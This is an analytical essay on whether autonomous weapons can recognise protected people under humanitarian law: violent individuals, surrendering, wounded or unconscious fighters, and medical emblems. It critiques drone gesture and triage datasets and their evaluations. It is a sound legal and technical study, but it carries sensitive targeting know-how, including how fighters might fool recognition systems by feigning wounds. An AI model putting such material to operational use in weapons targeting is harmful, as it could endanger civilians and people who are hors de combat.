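*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018) tried to identify "violent individuals" from drone images. Its system first finds each person and then estimates the position of 14 points on the body, such as the elbows and knees. It calculates the angles between the limbs and passes them to a classifier, which labels the posture as punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking, strangling or neutral. The classifier receives only these angles, so it has no direct information about weapons or context.

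To build the dataset, 25 volunteers acted out these attacks while a drone filmed them from heights of 2 to 8 metres. The system was 94.1% accurate in images with one violent person and 84.0% accurate in images with five. DroneLife's *drones to pinpoint thugs in crowds* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for ten people and quotes Singh as explaining that the system had failed to detect some of them. Shooting was the hardest act to recognise, at 82%.

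Even the 94% is probably optimistic. Security Today's *Drones Using AI to Spot Violent Behavior in Crowds* (2018) points out that the volunteers stood well apart and exaggerated their movements. The researchers divided the recorded poses at random between training and testing, so the same volunteers could appear in both. In the images, 48% of the people were acting violently, far more than in almost any real crowd. Singh and colleagues report accuracy for each violent act, but not how often the system flagged peaceful people as violent.

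Current models estimate posture much more accurately than earlier ones, but violence is a poor guide to a person's status in war. Two civilians fighting over food are not committing an act of war, and a medic giving chest compressions could look like an attacker. A soldier asleep in a tent is doing nothing violent but is usually a lawful target.

### Why direct participation is harder still

The proxies discussed so far are visible, but whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities often depends on what an act leads to and what it is for. The ICRC's 2009 guidance treats driving ammunition to an active firing position at the front line as direct participation, but not driving it from a factory to a port. Both drivers could be in identical trucks on the same stretch of road, and camera footage of that stretch would not distinguish them.

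A drone could follow the truck to see where it goes. The ICRC's example of the weapons thief is harder because the answer depends on motive. A model that receives only the video of the theft has to give the same label to a thief who wants money and one who is helping the enemy, so it will be wrong about one of them. A better camera or model would not remove this error.

An army might learn the thief's purpose by intercepting a call to a buyer or watching the thief hand the weapons to enemy fighters. But this evidence may arrive only as the thief's participation in hostilities is ending, and protection from attack returns when participation ends. A system that waits for proof of purpose may therefore get it too late to attack lawfully. If the system acts on the theft alone, it will sometimes kill an ordinary criminal. Abstaining in every such case respects the rule on doubt but lets some lawful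 targets go.

### Whether vision-language models do better

Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, probably do better on the visible clues. They learn from far more varied images than a small detector does, so they should be less likely to mistake a crisp packet for a gun. They can also use details that older systems had no label for, such as a hunting dog or a press badge. But there appears to be no published test of how accurately they judge whether people in an image are fighters.

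The closest tests measure how well a model can connect words to visible details, not whether it can tell a fighter from a civilian. *Explicit Logic Channel for Validation and Enhancement of MLLMs on Zero-Shot Tasks* (2026) includes an example in which a model has to find a person from a written description that mentions a US uniform, a helmet, a tactical vest and papers in the right hand. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists MOCO, a collection of military images with five captions each. A model does well on MOCO if it describes an image much as the annotators did.

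The training data have gaps like those in the older datasets. *Military-Labeled CLIP Crops (DVIDS sourced)* contains 4,844 objects cropped from US military images, 3,111 of them soldiers. It has a label for cars but none for civilians. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, generated the captions, so a model trained on them would learn any mistakes Gemini made in describing people.

Developers could also combine such a model with a database of legal rules. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB imagine an assistant that receives reports from sensors, looks up the relevant rules and tells an operator whether a target is permitted. Its catalogue of people would include military, civilian and wounded persons. Even if the assistant applied every rule correctly, its answer would be wrong if the sensors had reported a guard as a soldier. Language models can also get the law wrong. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang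 and colleagues (2026) found that some small models broke IHL in nearly 70% of the relevant decisions in written scenarios.

A direct test of a vision-language model would need images of people whose status is known from independent evidence, such as detention records or a later investigation. It would also need to include people who look alike but differ in status, such as hunters and insurgents with the same rifles. It would have to report how many civilians the model classified as fighters.

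## Can a machine recognise surrender?

A current model can probably recognise a textbook surrender, in which a soldier puts down a rifle, steps into the open and raises both hands. Nobody knows how often it would succeed on a battlefield, because the available accuracy figures are for other gestures, made by volunteers who wanted a drone to recognise them. Many real surrenders also look different from the textbook version, and some apparent surrenders are fake.

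### What counts as surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", but it doesn't list the signs. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, set out a three-part test for soldiers. They draw heavily on a 2018 study by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, who examined how military manuals treat surrender. A surrender is effective if:

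- the person does something that clearly shows an intention to stop fighting;
- the other side can reasonably be expected to notice this and respond to it in the circumstances;
- the person submits unconditionally to the captor and continues to obey reasonable orders.

Raised hands are not always enough to show surrender. A soldier who raises his hands and then refuses an order to lie down has not surrendered, so a system would have to keep watching him after the gesture.

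On land, the most widely accepted sign of surrender is to lay down weapons and raise both hands. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol adds that soldiers taken by surprise may raise their hands while still carrying weapons. A target profile that spared people with raised hands only when no rifle was visible would permit attacks on some of these soldiers.

States disagree about what a white flag means. The manuals of Belgium, France and Cameroon treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States treats it as a request to negotiate. According to Canada's and Côte d'Ivoire's manuals, it does not necessarily mean surrender. According to Britain's manual, the flag is legally only a request to communicate, but in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small groups show it during a fight.

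Accepting a surrender can be deadly when it is unclear who is surrendering. At Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender, and Argentine fire killed them. Those who fired may not have known about the flag. A model could detect such a flag perfectly and still fail to identify which of the people nearby were giving up.

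Cameras can also miss a decisive fact, such as a hidden weapon. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, an insurgent leader named Tamás Kaszás argued with officers while carrying a handgun in his coat pocket. Video would have shown an apparently unarmed man until he drew the gun. The officers then had him shot, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2008 that he had not clearly signalled surrender.

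Timing also makes surrender hard to recognise. In the ICRC's example, one soldier is laying down a rifle and another is about to shoulder one, and the difference may become clear only a second later. A drone with no friendly troops nearby can wait, but one protecting a patrol may not be able to.

Jasutis and colleagues describe a harder case, in which 40 fighters lay down their weapons 200 metres away and start walking towards their captors. At 50 metres, 20 of them begin to run. They could be attacking or fleeing fire from their own side. Jasutis and colleagues consider it relevant whether anyone had told them not to run, but silent drone video would not show that.

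### Gestures filmed from drones

*UAV-GESTURE* (Perera, Law and Chahl, 2019) is an outdoor dataset of 13 of the signals used to direct aircraft and helicopters. A model that tracked the positions of people's joints recognised 91.9% of the signals. *UAV (Unmanned Aerial Vehicles)* (2024), a survey of drone datasets, notes that the camera moved and people faced different ways, so the recordings are fairly realistic in some respects, but there are only 119 clips.

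*Fitting, Comparison, and Alignment of Trajectories on Positive Semi-Definite Matrices* (2019) reports 92.4% accuracy for another method on the same clips, which show 11 people. Both methods did far better than random guessing among the 13 signals, which would be right about 8% of the time. But a system with this accuracy can still confuse signals with opposite meanings, and the paper gives an example in which the method confused "all clear" and "not clear".

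These volunteers performed set signals for the camera. A surrendering soldier may have only one working arm or be standing in a trench that hides his body below the chest. Even a cooperative prisoner may not have his hands in the air. Jasutis and colleagues list lying on the ground and crawling on the knees among the safe ways to surrender.

A surrendering soldier can hold the pose, which gives a model more chances to recognise it than a brief signal would. If a model recognised raised hands in only half of all frames, and its errors were independent, it would miss them in ten consecutive frames about once in 1,000 attempts. But the errors would often share a cause. For example, a branch that hides a man's arms in one frame will probably hide them in the next.

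### Six people in both training and testing

Some gesture recognition scores are even higher. *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning* (Liu and Szirányi, 2021) reported 99.1% accuracy on ten gestures and postures. These included waving both arms to call for help and waving one arm to cancel the call, but not surrender. Software reduced each body to 18 points, such as the elbows and knees, and a small neural network used them to classify the gesture or posture. The researchers tested the system in a laboratory, with the drone 2 to 3 metres from the person.

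In February 2026, Varga, in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, argued that this score cannot show how well the system works on strangers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Six members of the laboratory performed the gestures, which produced 9,869 training and test examples.
2. Liu and Szirányi used 90% of the examples for training and 10% for testing.
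3. One person out of six is about 17% of the group. If each person contributed a similar number of examples, the researchers could not have created a 10% test set by holding out whole people.
4. Varga therefore infers that they pooled all the frames and divided them at random. Each person would then have supplied roughly 1,480 training examples and 160 test examples.
5. The network could score well by learning how these six people stand and move, without learning to recognise the same gestures in anyone else.

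This is data leakage, meaning that information about the test examples reached the model during training. Video makes it worse because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the examples were consecutive frames, a typical test frame would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. The test would then mostly measure whether the network could recognise near-copies of its training frames.

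The arithmetic about the six people is the strongest part of the critique. Varga also finds it suspicious that the test scores ran slightly ahead of the training scores while the network was learning, and reports that three chatbots agreed. This evidence is weaker, because the question to the chatbots mentioned leakage, and training software often averages the training score over a whole pass through the data, which makes it lag behind a test score taken at the end. The final training score was also higher than the final test score, at 99.5% compared with 99.1%.

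Varga did not retrain the network with some people held out, so we don't know how far its accuracy would fall on new people, though it could still be good. To find out, the researchers could train on five people, test on the sixth, and repeat this until each person had been left out once. Larger datasets already keep people separate. HaGRID, a collection of more than a million images of hand gestures, puts each person in only one of its training, validation and test sets.

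Leakage is common in many fields besides gesture recognition. Varga cites a review by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 fields. The system for spotting violence from drones, discussed earlier, had a similar weakness.

Liu and Szirányi also acknowledge that their system did not recognise people who were only partly in view and had difficulty with people lying on the ground. Such a system could therefore fail to recognise soldiers who surrender from cover or obey an order to lie down.

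It is unclear whether there is a public dataset of battlefield surrenders, real or staged. None of the gesture datasets above includes any, though armies that have accepted surrenders by drone presumably have footage. A useful dataset would also need people who look as if they are surrendering but aren't, such as a soldier throwing a grenade or a villager steadying a load on her head. Otherwise a model could score well by treating every raised arm as a surrender.

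### Reading an intention

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks recognising gestures is only part of the problem. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he accepts that machines could distinguish military from civilian objects in at least some kinds of warfare. The machines would still have to notice when a correctly identified soldier stopped being a lawful target.

Signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may not share conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy. They also intend to make this so plain to the enemy that ignoring it would be unreasonable. Giving the signal sincerely changes the soldier's status, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise. Sparrow argues that humans evolved to read each other's intentions and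 that machines would struggle to match this ability.

Part of this argument is out of date, because vision models have improved much faster than Sparrow expected. He wrote that reliable real-time object recognition from a moving system was beyond the best computer vision, and expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Current models can probably describe a man dropping a rifle and raising his hands, at least when they have a clear view.

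The point about intentions holds up better, but a machine could handle many surrenders by recognising the usual outward signs, without any deeper understanding of the people surrendering. Article 41 requires a clear expression of intent, and human soldiers also have to judge intent from what they can see and hear. The machine would be most likely to fail when someone used an unfamiliar sign or when the context changed a sign's usual meaning.

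How good the machine has to be depends on the standard. Sparrow considers three, without choosing between them: the actual performance of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Suppose, using invented numbers, soldiers recognise 80% of surrenders in practice and 95% when they take proper care. A machine that recognised 90% would save lives if it replaced typical soldiers, but would fall short of what we already demand of them.

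Sparrow also looks for ways to avoid the problem. A human could approve every attack, but the weapon would then be useless without a communications link and slower than its designers intended. Asking a human only in doubtful cases would not help someone whose surrender the machine had missed with high confidence. An army could instead allow the weapon to attack only people who are firing, since they have clearly not surrendered. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon was near, which the law permits. He also considers electronic surrender beacons, but doubts that irregular fighters would have them.

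Sparrow thinks the most promising option is to limit autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to see or has no agreed form. Tank crews usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew gathers on deck. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. This approach offers little help with infantry in towns and forests, where he thinks perceiving surrender and interpreting its context are both hardest.

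### Seconds or hours to surrender

A weapon may not need to recognise surrender if nobody has time to surrender after its launch. Sparrow describes such a weapon as on a "tight leash". The person launching it can see the possible targets and check that none of them is surrendering.

Sparrow draws a comparison with a torpedo, which can take as long as 40 minutes to reach a distant ship. If the ship's crew surrendered during that time, their deaths would be a tragedy, but he argues that whoever fired the torpedo would not be to blame. The comparison is weaker for a drone with a working video link, because its operator may see the surrender in time and would then have to call off the attack under Article 57.

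A weapon on a "long leash" may search a wide area for hours and choose targets that nobody picked out at launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a soldier under attack has a 1% chance of surrendering in any ten-minute period. The chance that he surrenders is then about 0.025% during a drone's final 15 seconds of flight, but about 11% over two hours. Sparrow points out that the risk of striking someone who has surrendered doesn't keep rising in proportion to time, because captors eventually take prisoners away.

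Sparrow raises two objections to the argument a commander could make that the overall risk is still low enough. First, if attackers owe precautions to each person they might kill, a low average risk is not enough, because no human has checked whether this particular person has surrendered. Second, sending out a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may come close to ordering that no quarter be given, which IHL forbids. Sparrow concedes that the second objection depends on how one reads the ban. The ban clearly rules out deliberately denying people the chance to surrender, but it may not require an attacker to safeguard that chance.

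The ICRC (2022) argues for ruling out autonomous weapons that target people, partly to protect fighters who are hors de combat. A less sweeping response would be to limit how long such a weapon can search, which would reduce the risk to them without requiring better perception.

### Out of the fight without a signal

Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that some fighters are protected before they signal surrender. They focus on the parts of Article 41 that cover people in the enemy's power or unable to defend themselves, so they are not replying directly to Sparrow. But if they are right, a machine that recognised every surrender would still attack people it should spare.

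In Umbrello and Wood's main example, a column of tanks meets Iraqi foot soldiers in the desert. The soldiers have only small arms and no radio, so they can neither damage the tanks nor call for help. Umbrello and Wood say these soldiers are arguably hors de combat, even though they are healthy and armed and have not surrendered. If the tanks had infantry walking beside them, the Iraqis could kill some of those troops and so would be lawful targets.

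The argument also applies to drones. A company of riflemen in the hills may be powerless against a high-flying Reaper drone on its way to another target, but not against a ground team that the same drone escorts on another day. A recognition system would therefore have to classify identical video of the riflemen differently in each case. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single rule for recognising hors de combat status can work for every weapon, and that commanders must be able to change the targeting rules as the situation changes.

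Most armed forces would probably reject the wider protection. IHL generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, including those retreating, and armies use artillery and aircraft so that the people they hit cannot hit back. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to the case of a distant supply train, which an army may lawfully bomb even though the soldiers aboard are defenceless. They also accept that people can reasonably disagree about the soldiers in the desert. It is easier to accept their more modest point that whether someone is in the enemy's power depends on both sides, so a camera pointed at one side records only part of the evidence.

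### What feigned surrender does to the signal

The ban on perfidy protects people who surrender sincerely, because soldiers will stop accepting surrenders if the gesture often comes before an attack.

In several documented cases, fighters have used surrender as a cover for attacks. In Iraq in 2003, people pretending to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes. According to Jasutis and colleagues, American soldiers then became much more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. In 2001, the head of Sri Lanka's army said that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners from the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, because its fighters hid suicide bombers among people giving themselves up. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. They had refused Iraqi forces' demand to come forward in small groups.

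Even a small share of fake surrenders can create a much larger risk for a patrol that captures a group. To take invented numbers, suppose that 2 of every 100 people who raise their hands are faking, that the fakers are spread at random, and that a patrol captures ten people with raised hands. The chance that the group includes at least one faker is about 18%. If 20 in 100 are faking, the chance is about 89%, although most people who raise their hands are still sincere. A model that recognised raised hands perfectly would not reduce either figure, because fakers raise their hands too.

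Context sometimes reveals that a surrender is false, and Sparrow notes that an attack can be lawful when it is reasonable to conclude this. But that judgement is much harder than recognising the gesture. Even if a unit has feigned surrender and then opened fire, the machine would have to determine with confidence that the same people were feigning surrender again.

A drone can hold fire in doubtful cases more often than a patrol can, because the army may lose only a machine if the surrender is fake. But fighters could raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up their rifles once it had left. Sparrow treats this as perfidy too, although the Protocol's ban applies only when someone uses the pretence to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

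Some people who surrender and later take up arms again may have surrendered sincerely. Sparrow points out that people who surrender to a drone may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if no troops come to collect them. An army that saw this happen repeatedly might start to treat every surrender to a drone as a trick.

### Surrendering to a drone

People have been surrendering to drones since at least 1991. During the Gulf War, a US Navy Pioneer drone flew low over Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, to inspect damage from naval shelling. Several Iraqi soldiers signalled to it that they wanted to surrender, and coalition troops later landed and took them prisoner.

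Ukraine has turned this into a procedure through a project called "I Want to Live". Jasutis and colleagues describe how it worked in early 2023:

1. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, and an operator records his details and passes them to the relevant state bodies and military units.
2. The soldier receives instructions and the coordinates of a meeting place.
3. He waits there for a drone, makes visual contact with it and raises his hands.
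4. The drone's human operator moves it up and down to acknowledge the surrender.
5. The soldier slowly follows the drone to Ukrainian troops. If he loses sight of it, he waits for another one.

Other Ukrainian drones carried loudspeakers that broadcast invitations to surrender. The project's spokesman said in January 2023 that the hotline had received roughly 200 to 300 calls a day since September, and that the project had received more than 4,000 requests to surrender across all channels. Neither figure measures how many soldiers actually surrendered, and the project had an interest in appearing successful.

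The procedure removes much of the difficulty Sparrow describes. The operator already knows that someone intends to surrender, where he will be and roughly when, so the raised hands only confirm it. A machine could probably handle that confirmation well. A soldier who decides to surrender when an attack drone is already diving at him has made no such arrangement, and the drone may reach him within seconds.

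It is unclear how often drones in Ukraine have struck people who were trying to surrender, partly because the side flying the drone usually controls the footage. In a documented case from Iraq, the crew of an Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender, according to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010. A military lawyer advised that people "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them. The crew had recognised the surrender from the air, so better perception would not have saved the men.

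The legal question behind that advice also affects drones, because most of them cannot take prisoners. Under the US *Law of War Manual*, a surrender must be feasible for the other side to accept, which includes being able to take custody safely. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition, arguing that Article 41 protects people as soon as they clearly express an intention to surrender, whether or not anyone is there to capture them. Under the US reading, a drone's software might have to estimate whether friendly troops could reach a man with his hands up. Under the other reading, it would only have to recognise that he was surrendering and hold its fire.

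## Can a machine recognise that someone is wounded or unconscious?

IHL protects fighters left defenceless by wounds or unconsciousness even if they give no signal, so an attacker has to notice their condition. Robots can do part of this if they can get within a few metres and take several minutes. In the most detailed published field test, one team's robots correctly judged whether 16 of the 19 people they found had trouble breathing, but correctly assessed the eyes of only 8. There appears to be no published test of a weapon doing the same job.

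The field test was part of the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition that the US military's research agency held in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Teams sent drones and ground robots into staged battles and disasters to find casualties and assess them without touching them. Volunteers and manikins played the casualties. Some lay under debris or inside vehicles, and there was dust, fog and background noise. The competition was meant to help medics decide whom to treat first. It tests some of the perception a weapon would need, but under rules designed for rescue.

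### Nine questions about each casualty

Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, report how a Carnegie Mellon University team called Chiron did in the first event, where it came fourth of 11. For each casualty, the robots could answer nine questions:

- **Urgent signs:** is there severe bleeding, and is there respiratory distress?
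- **Wounds:** is there a wound to the head, torso, arms or legs?
- **Alertness:** are the eyes open, and are speech and movement normal, abnormal or absent?

Teams earned 4 points for each correct answer about bleeding or breathing in the "golden window" and 2 points after it. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) defines this window as the first half of the scenario, which lasted up to 30 minutes. The four wound answers earned 2 points if all were correct and 1 point if at least two were. The three alertness answers were scored the same way, so the maximum was 12 points per casualty. Teams lost no points for wrong answers, so they had no reason not to guess.

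Chiron's robots often had no reading to report, so the team added a Bayesian network, which estimates the signs a robot hasn't detected from the ones it has. The table covers 20 casualties in two scenarios, an open battlefield and a convoy ambush. The robots found all but one of the casualties.

| Sign | Right answers, sensors alone | Right answers, with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory distress | 5 of 6 | 16 of 19 |
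| Severe bleeding | 6 of 12 | 12 of 19 |
| Head wound | none attempted | 15 of 19 |
| Torso wound | none attempted | 11 of 19 |
| Leg wound | 8 of 14 | 11 of 19 |
| Arm wound | 3 of 14 | 8 of 19 |
| Eyes | 0 of 1 | 8 of 19 |
| Speech | 3 of 8 | 7 of 19 |
| Movement | none attempted | 8 of 19 |
| All nine | 25 of 55 | 96 of 171 |

The robots had nine questions to answer about each of 20 people, or 180 in total. The share they answered correctly rose from 14% to 53%, mostly because they answered three times as many questions. Their accuracy on the questions they answered rose only from just under half to 56%.

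### How the network fills a gap

The network consists of variables joined by arrows, which run from causes such as a head wound to effects such as closed eyes. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes, or "parents". Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete set of signs:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

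No suitable dataset of mass casualties existed, so the team interviewed three specialists in emergency medicine and turned their judgements into probabilities. If the specialists thought that one sign almost always caused another, the team set the probability between 0.8 and 0.95. For moderate links, it chose a value between 0.4 and 0.6. It set the probability of closed eyes given a head wound at 0.7.

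The network can reason in both directions along an arrow. Suppose that 30% of casualties have a head wound, and that 20% of those without one have their eyes closed. (These two numbers are invented.) If a robot sees closed eyes but can't see the rest of the head, the probability of a head wound rises from 30% to 60%:

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.6

If the robot detects the head wound but not the eyes, the network's best answer is "closed". This answer relies on the estimated 0.7 probability that someone with a head wound has closed eyes, not on any observation of this person's eyes. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the answer is wrong for three in ten people with head wounds, including everyone who is awake with their eyes open. If a blast knocked someone out without leaving a visible wound, the network would probably answer "open". More computation on the same readings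 cannot correct these mistakes, but a camera sharp enough to show the eyes can.

This kind of inference makes sense for a medic, because a robot that sees an amputation should warn of heavy bleeding even if the blood is out of view. If the network left the direct readings unchanged, 71 of the 116 answers it added were right, or 61%, which is more accurate than the direct readings. But we don't know how much of this a much simpler program could have matched. One that always answered "no head wound" might also have done well if few casualties had one.

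The evidence on consciousness is especially weak. All 19 answers about movement were inferred, as were at least 18 of the 19 about eyes. Random guessing among the three possible answers about eyes ("open", "closed" and "not testable") would get at least 8 of 19 right about 28% of the time.

### The 2025 scores and the 2026 final

The 2025 event had two courses, a C-130 aircraft crash and a night ambush, and DARPA (2025) added smoke, darkness and visual obstructions. DARPA also changed the scoring so that each alertness answer earned 2 points if right and lost 2 if wrong, according to its *Systems Competition* page. Under that rule, Chiron's 2024 answers about eyes, speech and movement would have lost 22 points overall, so the team would have done better to leave them blank.

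DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, won with 728 points. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, scored 630, and Coordinated Robotics scored 546. Chiron came sixth of nine with 357. A first assessment could earn up to 33 points per casualty, but DARPA doesn't give the number of casualties, so these totals can't be converted into percentages. Performance also varied a lot between courses, with DART scoring 536 on one and 192 on the other. RoboScout won an award for finding the most casualties, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*.

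The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City in Texas. It began with four "gates", each testing a separate skill with a score out of 100. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) give this formula for finding casualties:

score = 100 × [sum of (L − 0.5K) over all checks] / (C × T)

- **L** is the number of casualties found by the time of each check, and **K** is the number of false reports by then.
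- **C** is the number of casualties on the course.
- **T** is the number of checks, which happen every 5 seconds for 15 minutes.

A team that found all 10 casualties halfway through would score 50, and four false reports at the same moment would lower this to 40. The prize for this gate required finding at least 60% of the casualties. The prizes for rapid triage and for detailed assessment each required 60% accuracy in sorting casualties by urgency. These thresholds roughly indicate what the organisers considered a good result.

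Alertness was scored as the share of all required answers that were right. A wrong answer counted the same as a missing one, so guessing again carried no penalty. That suits a contest, but a weapon that follows the rule on doubt would need to detect when its answers are uncertain.

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize in the DARPA Triage Challenge with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots. In the last scenario, a tornado had just hit an outdoor market, leaving 54 casualties (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, while others were slumped in cars or walking around asking for help.

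DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* explains that the grand prize round combined five measures of how well robots and medics worked together, including how many severely injured people the medics reached in time. The prize therefore does not show how accurately the robots assessed people. The page had no results ten days after the awards ceremony.

The robots have probably improved since 2024, because the courses became harder and teams had to do more without human help. But the scoring changed every year, so the official figures don't show how much they improved. RoboScout's rise from third to second to first shows only that it improved relative to its rivals.

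### Injured people who can still fight

Even a perfect triage system would not answer the legal question, which is whether someone can still defend themselves. Medics want to know who will die without treatment. The categories in DARPA's 2026 rules show the difference:

| Triage category | Definition | Could the person still fight? |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent / haemorrhage | Life-threatening bleeding that needs treatment within 5 minutes | Possibly, until blood loss disables them |
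| Non-urgent / stationary | No apparent life-threatening injury, but unable to walk | Often, for example by firing with a broken leg |
| Non-urgent / ambulatory | No apparent life-threatening injury and able to walk | Usually, but not with two broken arms |
| Unresponsive | No limb movement and no sound after two spoken prompts | No, if the condition is genuine |

"Unresponsive" comes closest to the legal test, but it covers only the clearest cases. A soldier groaning and twitching after a head injury may be just as defenceless.

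A British project designed for the battlefield has the same problem. For *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), researchers used a drone to film healthy cadets acting out an arm injury, a head injury, limping and collapsing. They also filmed the cadets crawling and running, and labelled both "uninjured". A model trained on these labels could classify a wounded man dragging himself to safety as uninjured, and a limping rifleman as injured even though he can still shoot.

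The model classified 71.4% of the actions correctly from video alone and 85.7% when it also had data from chest sensors. An attacker would have only the video, because enemy soldiers don't wear the attacker's sensors. Nearly all the reported accuracies are exact sevenths, so the test seems to have been tiny, perhaps as few as seven clips. With only seven clips, the difference between 71.4% and 85.7% would be a single clip.

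### People who pretend to be wounded

In all of these tests, the human casualties were healthy people pretending to be injured, and the systems scored points for classifying them as injured. The tests therefore measure whether a machine recognises a convincing imitation of injury. Nobody played a fighter faking a wound, so the scores don't measure whether a machine could tell such a fighter from someone who is really wounded.

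Some of the cues are easy to fake. When Ahmad and colleagues checked which parts of the image influenced their model, they found that it recognised a head injury largely from a hand held to the head. A healthy sniper who lies still and ignores two spoken prompts is "unresponsive" under the 2026 definitions, and if he is breathing, he belongs in the first group for evacuation. That is sensible in a rescue, where the mistake wastes little more than a medic's time, but if an army sends troops past him, he could shoot some of them.

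A soldier who plays dead only to survive does not commit perfidy, but he is not hors de combat either. On video, he looks the same as a soldier playing dead to set up an ambush until one of them reaches for a weapon.

In a hypothetical example, 40 soldiers are lying still in a field. Thirty are too badly wounded to fight, and 10 are healthy and lying in wait. A system recognises 90% of the wounded soldiers but also mistakes 30% of the healthy ones for wounded. If a weapon attacks everyone the system doesn't classify as wounded, it attacks 3 wounded soldiers and 7 healthy ones. If the healthy soldiers learn to feign injury well enough that the system mistakes 80% of them for wounded, the weapon still attacks 3 wounded soldiers but only 2 healthy ones. Most of the people it attacks are then protected persons, and the army using it has a strong reason to stop trusting the system's classifications.

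Pulse and breathing are harder to fake than posture, but they may not be enough to tell whether someone is wounded or unconscious. A frightened man in hiding can have a fast pulse, and so can a man who is losing blood. These signs are also difficult to measure from a distance. To win the prize for vital signs in 2026, a team had to measure both pulse and breathing correctly for only three casualties, who were played by actors. The rules allowed an error of 5 heartbeats or 3 breaths per minute, and robots could ask the actors to hold still for up to 30 seconds.

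### Two metres away, or diving from the sky

Ground robots in the challenge could come within 2 metres of a casualty. Drones had to stay between 1 and 10 metres away, depending on their weight, but could return for another look. An attack drone flying at 30 metres per second covers its last 300 metres in ten seconds. That is too little time to speak to someone twice and wait for a reply, and much shorter than the one-minute breathing measurement that the rules compare with a robot's estimate. Rusiecki and colleagues note that a drone's own movement can hide the slight rise and fall of a chest.

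The people on the courses also differed from those on a battlefield. Nearly everyone was a casualty, apart from some live responders and the staff, who wore yellow vests so that robots would not report them. One gate in the final included identifying people who were not casualties, but no course had enemy troops taking cover. Healthy soldiers lie down under fire, and the published scores don't show how often a system would classify them as wounded.

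Recognising the wounded matters most just after an attack, because the first strike may have disabled the people whom a second drone is about to hit. Smoke and dust from the explosion make them harder to see, but a surveillance drone that was already watching would have recorded where the blast was and who has moved since. Footage showing that a man was next to the explosion and hasn't moved for ten minutes is much better evidence that he is wounded or unconscious than a few seconds of video, although he could still be pretending.

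An army could avoid having to diagnose whether someone is wounded or unconscious by forbidding its autonomous weapons to attack anyone lying still. This would protect most unconscious people whom the system detects, but it would also spare snipers, sleeping soldiers and infantry under cover, so few armies would accept it. A narrower rule could spare anyone who was near an explosion and has stayed still since. To apply it, the system would have to track each person through the smoke and pass the information to the next drone before it strikes.

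## Would emblems and beacons solve the problem?

Emblems and beacons could protect many hospitals, ambulances and ships, but they would do little for most of the people whom IHL forbids attacking. Detecting a known mark is easier than judging someone's condition or intentions, but it helps only people who have a working mark and an enemy willing to look for it.

The oldest such mark is the red cross, which has identified military medical services since 1864. According to Chatham House, only people and objects with specific protection under IHL may use the emblem, such as medical staff, hospitals and ambulances that meet the treaty definitions. A farmer or surrendering rifleman who wore it would be misusing it.

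### Finding a red cross

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws labelled boxes around objects, on video of a mobile military hospital. It marked tents, trucks and the red crosses on them. A simple rule can then match a cross to a tent if the cross's box lies inside the tent's box. If a marked truck were parked in front of an unmarked tent, the rule would wrongly match the truck's cross to the tent. Devitt and colleagues show examples but report no miss rate.

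A current model can probably recognise a red cross on a white background easily in a clear image, but getting a clear image is harder. If each pixel covers 4 centimetres, a cross 1 metre wide is 25 pixels across, and each arm is about 8 pixels thick. A cross on the side of a truck looks flatter as the drone climbs. From 60 degrees above the horizontal it appears half as tall, and from directly overhead it disappears. Mud can turn the red and the white into one brown patch.

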